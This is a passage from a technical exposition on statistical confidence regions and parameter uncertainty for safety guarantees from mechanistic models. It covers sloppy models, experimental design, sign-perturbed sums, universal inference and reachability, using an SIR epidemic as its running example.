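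The prediction interval contains every $z$ for which this minimum stays within the same threshold. The calculation works even when some parameters are non-identifiable, because it needs only the quality of the best fit, not a unique set of parameters. In the reporting example, the profile of the true peak is flat from 154 to 307, while the profile of the known peak has one sharp minimum at 154.

An interval for the number of infectious people on one day has the stated confidence only for that day, so a series of daily intervals can fail on some day more than 5% of the time. For the limit of 250, the quantity to profile is the peak itself, which Kreutz and colleagues allow because $F$ can be any function of the states and parameters. The calculation also depends on finding the best fit every time. If the optimiser stops at a worse fit, the profile comes out too high and the interval may exclude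 a dangerous value. Raue and colleagues found jumps in two of their profiles where the fit switched to a different local minimum.

Kreutz and colleagues show the effect of measurement timing with a simulated reaction in which substance A turns into B and B into C. An experimenter measures only C, eleven times, with an error of 10% of the initial amount of A. Measurements spread over 100 time units gave finite intervals for A and B. When all eleven came in the first 20 time units, the data no longer limited the total amount of material, and the intervals for A and B lost their upper limits. C had reached only 40% of its final level by then.

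In their larger example, they estimated 14 parameters of a simulated eight-state signalling pathway from 33 measurements. The 90% confidence intervals for the two forms of the protein Raf stayed narrower than 40 nanomolar. For the fully activated form of another protein, Erk, the interval was as wide as 176 nanomolar about three minutes after the start. The same data and equations could therefore support a fairly tight bound on Raf but only a loose one on active Erk.

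## Models with many loosely determined parameters

The SIR equations have two unknown rates, but many scientific models have dozens. One of the best-studied is a model of how a line of rat cells responds to two growth factors, EGF and NGF. Kevin Brown and colleagues built it in 2004 and fitted its 48 parameters, mostly reaction rates, to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, the 95% confidence interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made narrow predictions about how the cells would behave with part of the network blocked, and experiments confirmed some of them. A safety guarantee may therefore not need a model with few unknown constants.

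### Stiff and sloppy directions

To see how this happens, consider the region of parameter values that fit the data nearly as well as the best ones. Let $\delta$ be a small change in the logarithms of the parameters, so that $\delta_i = 0.01$ raises parameter $i$ by about 1%. Using logarithms puts parameters with different units on the same scale. Near the best fit $\hat\theta$, the misfit $\chi^2$ rises by approximately

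$$\delta^{\mathsf T} F\, \delta, \qquad F_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}\, \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial \log\theta_i}\, \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial \log\theta_j},$$

where $y_k$ is the model's prediction for data point $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the measurement error. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix.

Parameter values with the same misfit form an ellipsoid whose axes point along the eigenvectors of $F$. Moving a distance $r$ from the best fit along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises $\chi^2$ by $\lambda r^2$. If the confidence region includes rises of up to $c$, it extends to $r = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$ in that direction, so an eigenvalue a million times smaller gives an axis a thousand times longer. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, because a small step along them noticeably changes the predictions, and directions with small eigenvalues are called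 sloppy.

Even the epidemic model can have a region with one very long axis. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, and the authority counts the infectious people after one, two and three weeks, with an error of 10% each time. The stiff direction raises $\beta$ by 2% for every 1% cut in $\gamma$, which changes the growth rate $\beta - \gamma$. The sloppy direction raises $\beta$ by 1% for every 2% rise in $\gamma$, so both increase by 0.02 and the growth rate stays the same. The eigenvalues are roughly 6,500 and 0.06, so the sloppy axis is more than 300 times as long as the stiff one. With a complete record of a large outbreak, the eigenvalues are the numbers of infections and recoveries, about 796 and 797, and the region is almost a circle. The equations are the same in both cases, so sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model.

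### Seventeen models from biology

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues computed these eigenvalues for 17 published models of systems such as the cell cycle, metabolism and circadian rhythms. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap separating important parameter combinations from unimportant ones. Few of the axes lined up with a single parameter.

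Gutenkunst and colleagues obtained these results by assuming continuous measurements of every molecule in the model. They also calculated how uncertain the parameters would be with 100 data points per parameter, each with a 10% error. In most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100%.

They then compared two ways of constraining the parameters of Brown's model, using each to predict how active the protein ERK would be after a dose of EGF with one branch of the network blocked. Only 24 of the 48 parameters affect this prediction.

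| Source of the parameter values | Uncertainty in the parameters | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One fit to all 14 experiments | More than a factor of 50 for each | Tight |
| Separate measurement of all 24 | 25% either way | About as tight |
| Separate measurement of 23, with an informed guess for the last | 25% either way, but a factor of 1,000 for the last | Probably useless |

Leaving out any one of about 18 of the 24 parameters had a similar effect. The fit did better because it excluded changes along the stiff directions, which would have worsened the match to the data, and let the parameters vary together along the sloppy directions, where the predictions hardly change. Measuring each parameter separately does not capture these directions. A verifier that stores one interval per parameter loses the same information, because a box around a long, tilted ellipsoid includes many models that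 the data exclude.

A fruit-fly model, also with 48 parameters, produced the right pattern of gene activity in the embryo for about one in 200 randomly chosen parameter sets. If all 48 parameters mattered equally, each could have only about a 10% chance of ruining the pattern. *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology* (Daniels, Chen and colleagues, 2008) points out that the success rate is much less surprising if the model is sensitive to only four or five combinations of parameters. Five combinations with a 35% chance each of being acceptable would give about the same rate.

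Not every model is sloppy. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) found that the eigenvalues for fitting a plane to data are all similar in size, whereas those for fitting 48 decay rates in a sum of exponentials span many orders of magnitude.

### When a prediction becomes loose

The same paper gives a formula for a prediction's uncertainty. Written along the axes of the ellipsoid, it is

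$$\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2 \approx \sum_k \frac{g_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $g_k$ is how fast the prediction changes along axis $k$. A sloppy direction has a tiny $\lambda_k$, so the prediction stays tight only if $g_k$ is tiny too. This is likely when the prediction resembles the data. Transtrum (2017), in a lecture on the subject, said that predictions without known parameters work when the new experiment carries the same information as the existing data.

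In the three-week epidemic, the peak depends on $R_0$, which falls by 1% when $\beta$ rises by 1% and $\gamma$ rises by 2%. That is why parameter pairs that produce nearly the same early counts could produce such different peaks.

An intervention can make a model's predictions less precise, as targeted vaccination did in the two towns. Suppose data on a binding reaction determine the ratio of the forward and reverse rate constants but not the value of either one. The model can then predict how much of the substance is bound at equilibrium, but not how quickly a drug that suddenly changes the concentrations will take effect.

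The formula can also give badly wrong ranges. For one prediction from Brown's model, its range was much wider than the one calculated by sampling parameter sets consistent with the data. In other cases, the range can be too narrow, which is worse for a guarantee. The formula assumes that $\chi^2$ is a parabola, but along a sloppy direction the parabola is so shallow that other terms determine how far the parameters can move and still be consistent with the data. Profiling the prediction avoids this assumption.

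### Sloppy parameters that data can determine

Sloppiness depends on the relative lengths of the confidence ellipsoid's axes, while practical identifiability depends on their absolute lengths. Chis and colleagues point out that if an experiment halves every axis, all the parameters become better known but the model is just as sloppy.

They also simulated a chain of 14 biochemical steps with 16 parameters. After they added experiments chosen to be informative, the confidence intervals averaged 4.7% and the widest was 10.5%, although the model was still sloppy. They then compared experimental designs with the same budget on a network of six genes. The design that minimised sloppiness gave an average confidence interval of 22.8%. A design that maximised the smallest eigenvalue gave 16.9%, even though it left the eigenvalues more unequal. Reducing sloppiness is therefore the wrong goal when designing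 experiments to support a guarantee.

A model can also be non-identifiable without being sloppy. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) describes models in which some processes are much faster than others. These models often have a wide gap between the eigenvalues that matter and those that don't, so a modeller can see which details to ignore. A sloppy model has no such gap, so there is no obvious point at which to stop including details.

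### Five experiments for 48 parameters

If sloppiness depends on the data, better experiments might remove it. Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) tested this on Brown's model in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*. They simulated 164,500 possible experiments, which combined different doses of the growth factors with 100-fold increases or decreases in up to three proteins. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10%. They then kept adding whichever experiment best complemented those already chosen. Five experiments were enough to determine all 48 parameters to within 10%.

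Choosing the experiments that were most informative on their own didn't work, even with 20 of them, because they tended to inform the same directions. The successful set varied the conditions under which enzymes worked. The model gives the rate of an enzyme reaction as

$$\frac{k_{\text{cat}}\, E\, S}{K_M + S},$$

where $E$ is the amount of enzyme and $S$ the amount of the substance it acts on. When $S$ is far below $K_M$, the rate is close to $(k_{\text{cat}}/K_M)\,E\,S$, so data reveal only the ratio of the two constants. Raising $S$ until the enzyme can't keep up reveals $k_{\text{cat}}$ separately.

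Apgar and colleagues conclude that uncertainty isn't inherent in biological models. They warn that a model calibrated on an incomplete set of experiments could be grossly wrong about a drug whose effect depends on parameter combinations those experiments left undetermined. But in their calculation they assumed that experimenters could measure every molecule in the model at 100 time points, and that the equations were right.

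Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna, in their *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"* (2011), attribute part of the improvement to having many more effective data points. White and colleagues put the number of data points in the five experiments at 7,000, about 100 times as many as Brown had. That increase alone would make every axis of the ellipsoid ten times shorter without changing its shape.

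White and colleagues raise the more serious objection that experiments designed to reveal the sloppy parameters can also reveal what the model leaves out. An enzyme binds to a substance and then converts it, but the formula above treats these two steps as one. White and colleagues wrote out both steps for every enzyme, which raised the number of parameters from 48 to 70, and used this larger model in place of real cells. They chose its constants so that the one-step formula would be wrong by at most 10% for any single reaction.

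They then simulated the five experiments with the larger model and fitted the original model to the results. If the original had been a good approximation, $\chi^2$ would have been about 7,000, but it was never below 96,000. They estimated that the parameters were still known to within about 40%, far more precisely than in the original fit, but the model's predictive power was "completely lost". Explaining the new data would have taken about 60 parameters.

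White and colleagues' other example used real measurements of how intestinal cells survive radiation. A six-parameter model of DNA repair fitted 19 experiments reasonably well and explained why a large dose followed by a small one had a different effect from the reverse. They searched 21,870 possible experiments for the most informative, and the expanded data set had 35. The model no longer fitted the data, and after refitting it couldn't reproduce the difference between the two dose orders.

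*Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design* (Hagen, White and Tidor, 2013), a later study from Apgar's group, doesn't settle the matter because it again used simulated experiments on the same pathway. Simulated data can show that a design would work if the equations were true, but it can't show whether they are true.

The results of White and colleagues are a reason to run such experiments before relying on a proof. An engineer who sees a $\chi^2$ of 96,000 knows that the equations are inadequate. Without the new experiments, the 48-parameter model would have continued to fit, and a verifier could have used it to certify an intervention outside the range where it works. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit can hide this kind of error, because one pathway with adjusted parameters may stand in for two parallel pathways in the real cell.

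Another option is to design experiments around the prediction instead of the parameters. *Trajectory-oriented Bayesian experiment design versus Fisher A-optimal design* compares a method based on the spread of predicted behaviour with one based on the Fisher matrix, using a 12-parameter model of transport inside cells. With data that were also simulated, the first method reduced uncertainty more in both the predictions and the parameters.

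### Removing parameters at the edge of a model

If a few combinations control the behaviour, it may be possible to write a smaller model with only those combinations as parameters. Deleting the parameters with the widest intervals doesn't work, because a parameter can be loose on its own and belong to a stiff combination.

The manifold boundary method is based on predictions instead. All the sets of predictions a model can make for the given experiments, as its parameters range over their allowed values, form a surface called the model manifold, in a space with one dimension per data point. For a sloppy model, this surface is typically long in a few directions and extremely thin in the others. If it is thinner than the measurement error in some direction, even an infinite change in the corresponding parameters makes no detectable difference in the predictions.

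The method removes one parameter at a time:

1. Find the sloppiest direction at the best fit.
2. Follow it across the surface until it reaches an edge.
3. See which parameters have gone to zero or infinity there, and take that limit in the equations.
4. Refit the smaller model and repeat.

For the enzyme reaction, the edge is where $k_{\text{cat}}$ and $K_M$ both go to infinity while their ratio $k = k_{\text{cat}}/K_M$ stays fixed. The formula becomes $k\,E\,S$, with one parameter instead of two. It is still a mechanistic equation, and a chemist can tell what it assumes.

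White and colleagues report that this procedure reduced Brown's model from 48 parameters to 18 while still explaining the original observations. The eigenvalues span more than 16 orders of magnitude in the 48-parameter version and fewer than four in the reduced version, where all are large enough for the data to determine the parameters.

However, reducing a model can remove uncertainty that matters for a guarantee. In the three-week epidemic, one edge of the surface is at $\gamma = 0$, where the reduced model has only $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, it predicts 19.7 infectious people after three weeks, compared with 18.7 for the true values. But nobody recovers in this model, so it predicts that all 1,000 people will eventually be infectious at once, whereas the true peak is about 153. This error happens to be cautious. In general, an engineer has to show that the removed combination has little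 effect on the safety bound, as well as on the data.

### Networks that stay near a low-dimensional surface

Large neural networks also seem to have far fewer effective degrees of freedom than weights. Mao and colleagues, in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), recorded the probabilities that networks assigned to each possible label as they trained. These predictions form a point in a space with between a million and 100 million dimensions, which moves as the network trains. Networks with different architectures, sizes, training methods and starting weights all followed paths near the same effectively low-dimensional surface. The result concerns the networks' predictions, so their weights could still be very different.

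This weakens the contrast between a mechanistic model with a few parameters and a network with millions. The networks' predictions varied much less during training than their number of weights would suggest, just as Brown's model can behave in fewer ways in the experiments it was built for than its 48 reaction rates would suggest.

The low dimension may have a different cause, though. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the low dimension comes from the task, not from a limit on what the networks can represent. The argument uses linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly and follow training paths similar to those of deep networks.

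If that is right, the finding helps a guarantee less than sloppiness in a mechanistic model does. When a model manifold is thin, no parameter values can move the predictions far in the thin directions, so a bound can cover all parameter values. The training result covers only the networks that training produced, so the others remain in the uncertainty set, as with the polynomials of degree 1,000. The networks were also classifiers, so the finding may not hold for networks that predict the next state of a physical system.

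## Confidence regions that hold with limited data

A safety guarantee requires a confidence region that contains the true parameter values as often as claimed with the data available, whether the model has two parameters or 48. The usual regions are certain to do this only in the limit of infinite data.

### Where the usual regions fall short

The simplest region is the Wald ellipsoid,

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\mathsf T} F\,(\theta-\hat\theta) \le \chi^2_{p,\,1-\alpha},$$

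where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix at the best fit $\hat\theta$. It assumes that estimates from repeated data sets are normally distributed around the true values, with a spread that matches the curvature at the best fit. Csáji, Campi and Weyer (2018), in *Sign-Perturbed Sums*, say that with finitely many data points such a region should serve only as a heuristic.

The likelihood-ratio region follows the shape of the likelihood, so it can be lopsided, and it is equivalent whether the modeller works with $R_0$ or its logarithm. But its threshold still comes from large-sample theory. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) lists the conditions behind that theory. The parameters must be identifiable, the likelihood must be smooth, and $F$ must be invertible, so the theory doesn't cover a model with flat directions. The standard theory also assumes that the true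 value isn't on the edge of its allowed range.

The epidemic example shows how the Wald interval can fail with little data near an edge. Suppose that early on, the authority follows infectious people for a combined 1.5 weeks and counts the people they infect. If $\beta = 2$, it should see three infections on average. If it sees $k$, the estimate of $\beta$ is $k/1.5$ and the Wald interval extends $1.96\sqrt{k}/1.5$ on either side. About one time in 20, it sees no infections. The estimate is then zero and the interval has no width, so the authority concludes with 95% confidence that the disease can't spread.

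Adding up the probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains $\beta = 2$ gives the real coverage:

| Infections expected | Wald interval | Likelihood-ratio interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 92% |
| 30 | 93% | 96% |

With three expected infections, nearly all the Wald interval's misses put $\beta$ too low, which is the dangerous direction.

More complicated models need simulation. *State Space Modeling of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process with Measurement Error* (2026) tests intervals for the parameter of a random process that keeps returning to its average, using 200 simulated data sets at each sample size. The table compares an interval from large-sample theory with one from the profile likelihood.

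| Observations | Coverage, large-sample | Coverage, profile | Median width, large-sample | Median width, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 3.40 | 4.61 |
| 500 | 82% | 96.5% | 1.97 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 95% | 1.47 | 1.34 |
| 5,000 | 95% | 94% | 0.72 | 0.67 |

With 200 data sets, coverage figures near 95% are uncertain by about three percentage points, so only the 82% and 86% figures are clear failures. At 500 observations, the large-sample intervals were typically wider than the profile intervals but still missed the true value more often. A modeller who checked the large-sample intervals only at 100 observations would have found nothing wrong. The study also used a single set of true parameter values, as coverage simulations often do, but a guarantee requires coverage to hold whatever the true values are.

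A threshold meant for one parameter is also too low when the proof depends on all the parameters at once. Suppose a verifier keeps every combination of parameters whose $\chi^2$ is within 3.84 of the minimum. Even with unlimited data, this region contains all the true values 85% of the time for two parameters and only about 5% of the time for ten. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (2023) checks how often a region for the model's solution contains the whole true curve. Across 5,000 synthetic data sets, regions built from the full likelihood contained it 95.4% of the time. Regions built from separate profiles contained it much less often, although the two kinds looked very similar when plotted.

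### Keeping every parameter that the noise allows

Set-membership estimation replaces the probability model with a limit on the size of the noise. Take the damped pendulum again, and suppose that gusts of air change its angular acceleration by at most $w$. After $T$ measurements, the region is

$$\bigcap_{t=1}^{T}\left\{(a,b) : \left|\dot\omega_t + a\sin\varphi_t + b\,\omega_t\right| \le w\right\}.$$

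Each measurement confines $(a,b)$ to a strip between two parallel lines, and the region is the polygon where all the strips overlap. If the limit $w$ is right, the polygon is certain to contain the true values, no matter how few measurements there are or how the gusts depend on one another.

The region can also shrink quickly. Suppose an engineer measures a constant 100 times, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average of the measurements gives a 95% interval about 0.23 wide. The set-membership interval is only about 0.04 wide on average, because some errors will have come very close to −1 and others very close to 1, which rules out all but a narrow range of values for the constant. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for nonlinear systems whose equations are linear in the unknown parameters,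 such as the pendulum. For common kinds of bounded noise, including uniform noise, the region's width falls roughly as $1/T$, while least-squares error falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The paper's simulations of a pendulum with two unknown parameters and a drone with seven agree with this.

The interval's width and reliability depend on the assumed error bound $w$. If the engineer in the example assumes errors of up to 1.5, the interval never gets narrower than 1. If the engineer assumes at most 0.9, each measurement has a 10% chance of excluding the true constant. Once large errors have occurred in both directions, the interval becomes empty, which reveals the mistake. Until then, the engineer can have a narrow, non-empty interval that excludes the true constant.

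The data must also cover the conditions in which a parameter affects the system. Musavi and colleagues construct a system with a term that is exactly zero until the state passes 4, then drive it with random inputs that never push the state beyond 3. The region doesn't shrink along that term's coefficient, no matter how long the experiment runs. This failure is at least safe, because the region keeps every value of the coefficient that the engineer originally allowed.

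The same method works for a neural network if the engineer freezes every layer except the last, because the output is then linear in the remaining weights. The guarantee holds only if some setting of those weights reproduces the real system to within the noise limit. Musavi and colleagues prove a bound on the region's width that grows with the square of the number of terms, so going from two terms to 64 multiplies the bound by about 1,000.

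Many kinds of noise have no firm limit. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos et al., 2026) bounds the average size of the noise over the whole data set instead of its size at each moment. For independent noise with thin tails, such as normal noise, theory gives a limit on how far that average can plausibly exceed its expected value. The region contains every parameter value that can explain the data without exceeding that limit. This also works for nonlinear systems that are linear in their parameters, but it needs far more data. With $N$ observations, the proven bound on the region's radius falls only as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many observations.

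This region can also expose a wrong assumption. When Brändle and colleagues simulated noise 10% larger than assumed, their region became empty with enough data. A chi-square region showed no sign of the error, and its coverage was 93% instead of 95%. Their 100 runs are too few to distinguish those two figures, but theory predicts some loss. For a single parameter, this much extra noise reduces 95% coverage to about 92.5%.

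### Flipping the signs of the noise

Csáji and colleagues' method, sign-perturbed sums, assumes that the noise terms are independent and that each is symmetric about zero, so an error of +3 is as likely as an error of −3. The noise need not be bounded, and its distribution can be unknown and can change from one measurement to the next.

Suppose that $y_t = \varphi_t\theta^* + N_t$, where $\varphi_t$ is a known input (no longer the pendulum's angle), $N_t$ is noise, and $\theta^*$ is a single unknown number. To decide whether a candidate $\theta$ belongs in the 95% region:

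1. Compute the errors the candidate would imply, $e_t = y_t - \varphi_t\theta$.
2. Add them up, weighted by the inputs, to get $H_0 = \sum_t \varphi_t e_t$. The least-squares estimate is the value of $\theta$ that makes this zero.
3. Flip a coin for every error to decide whether to reverse its sign, and compute the sum again. Do this 99 times to get $H_1, \dots, H_{99}$.
4. Rank all 100 sums by absolute size, and reject $\theta$ if $H_0$ is among the five largest.

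If $\theta = \theta^*$, the errors are the noise itself. Reversing the sign of symmetric, independent noise doesn't change its distribution, so $H_0$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among itself and the other 99 sums (a random draw settles ties). The procedure therefore rejects the true value with probability exactly 5/100, which gives exactly 95% coverage for any number of data points.

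If a candidate is far from the truth, its errors mostly push $H_0$ in one direction. With 25 measurements, inputs of 1, little noise and a candidate that is off by 1, $H_0$ is about 25 in size. The terms of the other sums mostly cancel, so their typical size is about 5. $H_0$ is almost certain to be among the largest, so the procedure rejects the candidate.

With several parameters, the sums become vectors and the procedure ranks their lengths. Csáji and colleagues compared the resulting regions with the exact ellipsoids available when the noise is known to be normal. With two parameters, their regions were 20% larger in area at 25 data points and 6% larger at 200, a small increase for a method that doesn't require knowing the noise distribution. Szentpéteri and Csáji prove in *Sample Complexity of the Sign-Perturbed Sums Method* (2024) that the regions shrink at the same rate as the classical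 ellipsoids.

Correlated noise is more of a problem. When each noise term included 30% of the previous one, the nominal 95% region had 88.8% coverage in a million simulations, hardly better than the large-sample ellipsoid's 88.3%. Flipping signs in blocks of ten raised coverage to 94.4%, but that coverage was no longer guaranteed. Noise can also be asymmetric, as when a health authority misses cases but never invents any, so all its errors have the same sign.

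The original method assumes that the inputs are independent of the noise. This assumption fails when a system's next state depends on its current one, because past noise then affects later inputs. *Signed-Perturbed Sums Estimation of ARX Systems* (2024) extends exact coverage to such systems when they are linear. *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Separable Nonlinear Models* (Szentpéteri, Kovács and Csáji, 2026) separately extends it to models that are nonlinear in some of their parameters. The SIR curve of known cases, $y = K i(t)$, has this form because it is linear in $K$ and nonlinear in $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

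The method has two versions. The faster one uses the slope of the misfit, which is zero at every local optimum as well as at the best fit, so the region can include separate patches around poor fits. The slower one refits the model to every sign-flipped data set, and it avoided the extra patch in the paper's example. The patches don't affect coverage, but a verifier has to prove the bound for every model in them.

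Szentpéteri and colleagues tested both versions with 250 observations and noise so heavy-tailed that its variance was infinite, so the Wald ellipsoid had no justification even for large samples. Because this noise wasn't symmetric, they shuffled the errors instead of flipping their signs. Shuffling requires every order of the errors to be equally likely. Over 10,000 trials, the nominal 95% regions contained the true parameters 94.6% and 95.1% of the time. The method still assumes that the inputs don't depend on the noise. It would suit an epidemic curve with independent counting errors, but not one where transmission itself is random, because an extra infection in the first week affects every later count.

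### Splitting the data

Universal inference, the method of Wasserman and colleagues, works for any model whose likelihood someone can calculate. Split the data into two parts, $D_0$ and $D_1$. Use $D_1$ to compute an estimate $\hat\theta_1$ by any method, then use $D_0$ to compare it with each candidate:

$$T(\theta) = \frac{L_0(\hat\theta_1)}{L_0(\theta)}, \qquad C = \left\{\theta : T(\theta) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

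Here $L_0(\theta)$ is the probability of the data in $D_0$ under $\theta$. For 95% coverage, $1/\alpha = 20$, so the region keeps every candidate $\theta$ under which $D_0$ is at least one twentieth as probable as it is under $\hat\theta_1$.

The proof that this works takes two steps. Since $\hat\theta_1$ depends only on $D_1$, we can treat it as a fixed number while averaging over what $D_0$ might have been. If the true parameter is $\theta^*$, the average of $T(\theta^*)$ is

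$$\sum_{D_0} P_{\theta^*}(D_0)\,\frac{P_{\hat\theta_1}(D_0)}{P_{\theta^*}(D_0)} = \sum_{D_0} P_{\hat\theta_1}(D_0) \le 1,$$

where the sum runs over the data sets that are possible under $\theta^*$. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 exceeds 20 with probability at most 1/20. So the region misses $\theta^*$ in at most 5% of data sets. Nothing in the proof requires a large sample, a smooth likelihood or identifiable parameters. The proof does assume that the equations are right, as *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) emphasises, and that nobody chose them by looking at $D_0$.

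On the log-likelihood scale, the threshold for universal inference is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, regardless of the number of parameters. The chi-square threshold on the same scale is 9.15 for ten parameters. The two thresholds apply to different comparisons, so the lower one does not necessarily give a smaller region.

The likelihood-ratio region compares each candidate with the best fit to the same data. That fit partly follows the noise, so with ten parameters its log-likelihood is on average about 5 higher than that of the true values. Universal inference scores candidates on one half of the data, $D_0$, and compares them with an estimate from the other half. Because this estimate partly follows the noise in that other half, it scores about 5 lower on $D_0$ than the true values. The best fit to $D_0$ therefore scores about 10 higher than the estimate, and a candidate can fall about $3 + 10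 = 13$ below the best fit before the method rejects it. Since $D_0$ contains only half the data, a drop of that size also corresponds to a greater distance from the best fit than it would with the full data.

For normally distributed data, Wasserman and colleagues give formulas for both radii. Putting in 95% coverage gives:

| Parameters | Chi-square threshold | Universal threshold | Typical radius of the universal region, relative to the likelihood-ratio region |
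|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 3.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9.15 | 3.00 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 62.2 | 3.00 | 1.8 |

Needing three or four times as much data for the same precision is a serious drawback for an authority with one outbreak. The drawback may be worth accepting if the model has flat directions, because the likelihood-ratio region, though smaller, then has no known coverage.

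The region also depends partly on which random split is used. *Gaussian Universal Likelihood Ratio Testing* (2021) points out that averaging $T$ over many splits keeps its mean at or below 1, so the proof still works. However, *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (2024) warns that repeating the likelihood calculations can take a lot of computing time.

The method also works without exact optimisation. A poor $\hat\theta_1$ makes the region larger but doesn't reduce its coverage. Wasserman and colleagues show that an upper bound on the highest likelihood for each possible value is enough to profile a prediction such as the epidemic's peak, so coverage doesn't depend on an optimiser finding the best fit every time.

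### Regions for systems that keep learning

All the regions so far assume that someone fixes the amount of data in advance. An authority that recalculates its interval every week, and reopens schools as soon as the whole interval looks safe, has many chances to be wrong. With normally distributed data, checking a 95% interval at five evenly spaced times raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true value from 5% to about 14%. A controller that updates its model after every step checks far more often.

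Wasserman and colleagues adapt universal inference to this case by predicting each observation from the ones before it. Let $\hat\theta_{i-1}$ be an estimate from the first $i-1$ observations, and multiply the ratios together as data arrive:

$$R_t(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{p_{\hat\theta_{i-1}}(Y_i)}{p_\theta(Y_i)}.$$

At the true parameter, $R_t(\theta)$ starts at 1, and its expected value after the next observation is never more than its present value. By Ville's inequality, it has at most one chance in 20 of *ever* reaching 20. So, with probability at least 95%, the regions $\{\theta : R_t(\theta) \le 20\}$ all contain the true parameter, however long observation continues. The authority can therefore stop whenever it likes, and it can permanently discard any parameter that the region has ever excluded.

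This also holds when a controller chooses its actions based on what it has learned so far, as long as the model gives the probability of each observation given the past, as the SIR equations do. For least-squares estimates, *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification* (2026) uses a related class of inequalities to derive finite-sample regions intended for such adaptive uses.

In a variant, the modeller chooses a prior distribution over the parameters before seeing any data, then keeps every $\theta$ whose likelihood is at least one twentieth of the prior-weighted average likelihood. The coverage guarantee holds for any prior and, by the same gambling argument, at all times. If the prior is uniform in $\log R_0$ for $R_0$ between 0.5 and 10, the region determines $R_0$ to within about 18% after one large, completely recorded outbreak, compared with 10% for the interval that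 is valid for only one look at the data.

### Bayesian credible regions

Bayesian statisticians call the initial belief in that variant a prior. Multiplying it by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, a probability distribution for the parameters given the data. A 95% credible region is a set to which the posterior gives probability 0.95. It is valid at any sample size without large-sample theory, so it can look like an easy solution to the problem of limited data.

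But the 95% coverage depends on the prior. If the true parameters were random draws from the prior, credible regions would contain them 95% of the time on average. For any particular true value, coverage can be much higher or lower. Suppose experts are 95% sure that $R_0$ is within 10% of 2, and data from a large outbreak give an equally precise estimate. The 95% credible interval then contains $R_0$ about 99% of the time if $R_0$ is 2, but only about 41% of the time if it is 2.33. When it is 2.33, nearly all the intervals that miss it are too low.

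The 95% in a 95% confidence region describes how often the method works over repeated data sets, and the region from one particular data set can be plainly wrong. For example, a set-membership region based on a noise limit that probably holds is occasionally empty, even when the limit was chosen correctly. A credible region is never empty, and it also uses the prior, which is good evidence when it summarises hundreds of earlier outbreaks of the same disease. For a new disease, no such record exists, and the prior is mostly expert opinion.

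## From a set of parameters to a bound on behaviour

Once the data have produced a confidence region for the parameters, a verifier has to prove that the system behaves acceptably for every value in it. Running the model at the best estimate and a thousand other values isn't enough, because the region contains infinitely many.

In the epidemic, one large, completely recorded outbreak narrows $R_0$ to between about 1.8 and 2.2. The peak given by the large-population formula always rises with $R_0$, so the verifier needs to check only $R_0 = 2.2$. That value gives a peak of 187 infectious people, which leaves a margin of about 60 below the limit of 250 to allow for chance. In most models, risk doesn't depend so simply on the parameters, so the verifier has to work with whole sets of values at once.

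### Enclosing every trajectory

The reachable set contains every state a system can enter, given its possible starting states, parameters and disturbances. Verifiers can rarely compute it exactly for differential equations, so they compute an enclosure, a larger set that contains it. If the enclosure includes no unsafe state, the model is safe for every parameter value in the region. If it does, either the model is unsafe or the enclosure is too loose. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) helps to tell these cases apart by computing sets that contain only reachable states, so the model can reach any unsafe state found in them.

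The simplest enclosures come from running an ordinary step-by-step solver with intervals in place of numbers. Suppose nobody is left to infect, $\gamma = 1$ per week, and between 90 and 110 people are infectious. Over a tenth of a week, about a tenth of them recover, so the new count is $I - 0.1I$. A real verifier also adds a bound on the error from taking a finite step. Interval arithmetic subtracts between 9 and 11 recoveries from between 90 and 110 people, which gives 79 to 101. The correct range is 81 to 99, because 90 infectious people would have 9 recoveries, not 11. After ten such steps, the interval is 52 people wide, while the true range is only 7 wide. Using an interval for an uncertain $\gamma$ widens the result further.

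Writing the step as $0.9I$ removes this problem, but a similar one, which engineers call the wrapping effect, arises when two quantities interact. In suitable units, the state of a frictionless pendulum making small swings moves around a circle in the plane of angle and speed. A square of possible states turns without changing size. After an eighth of a turn it stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. If the verifier draws a new box at every eighth of a turn, the box is 16 times as wide after one full swing. Shorter steps increase the widening, which approaches a factor of $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$.

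Zonotopes avoid it for rotations. A zonotope is a set of the form

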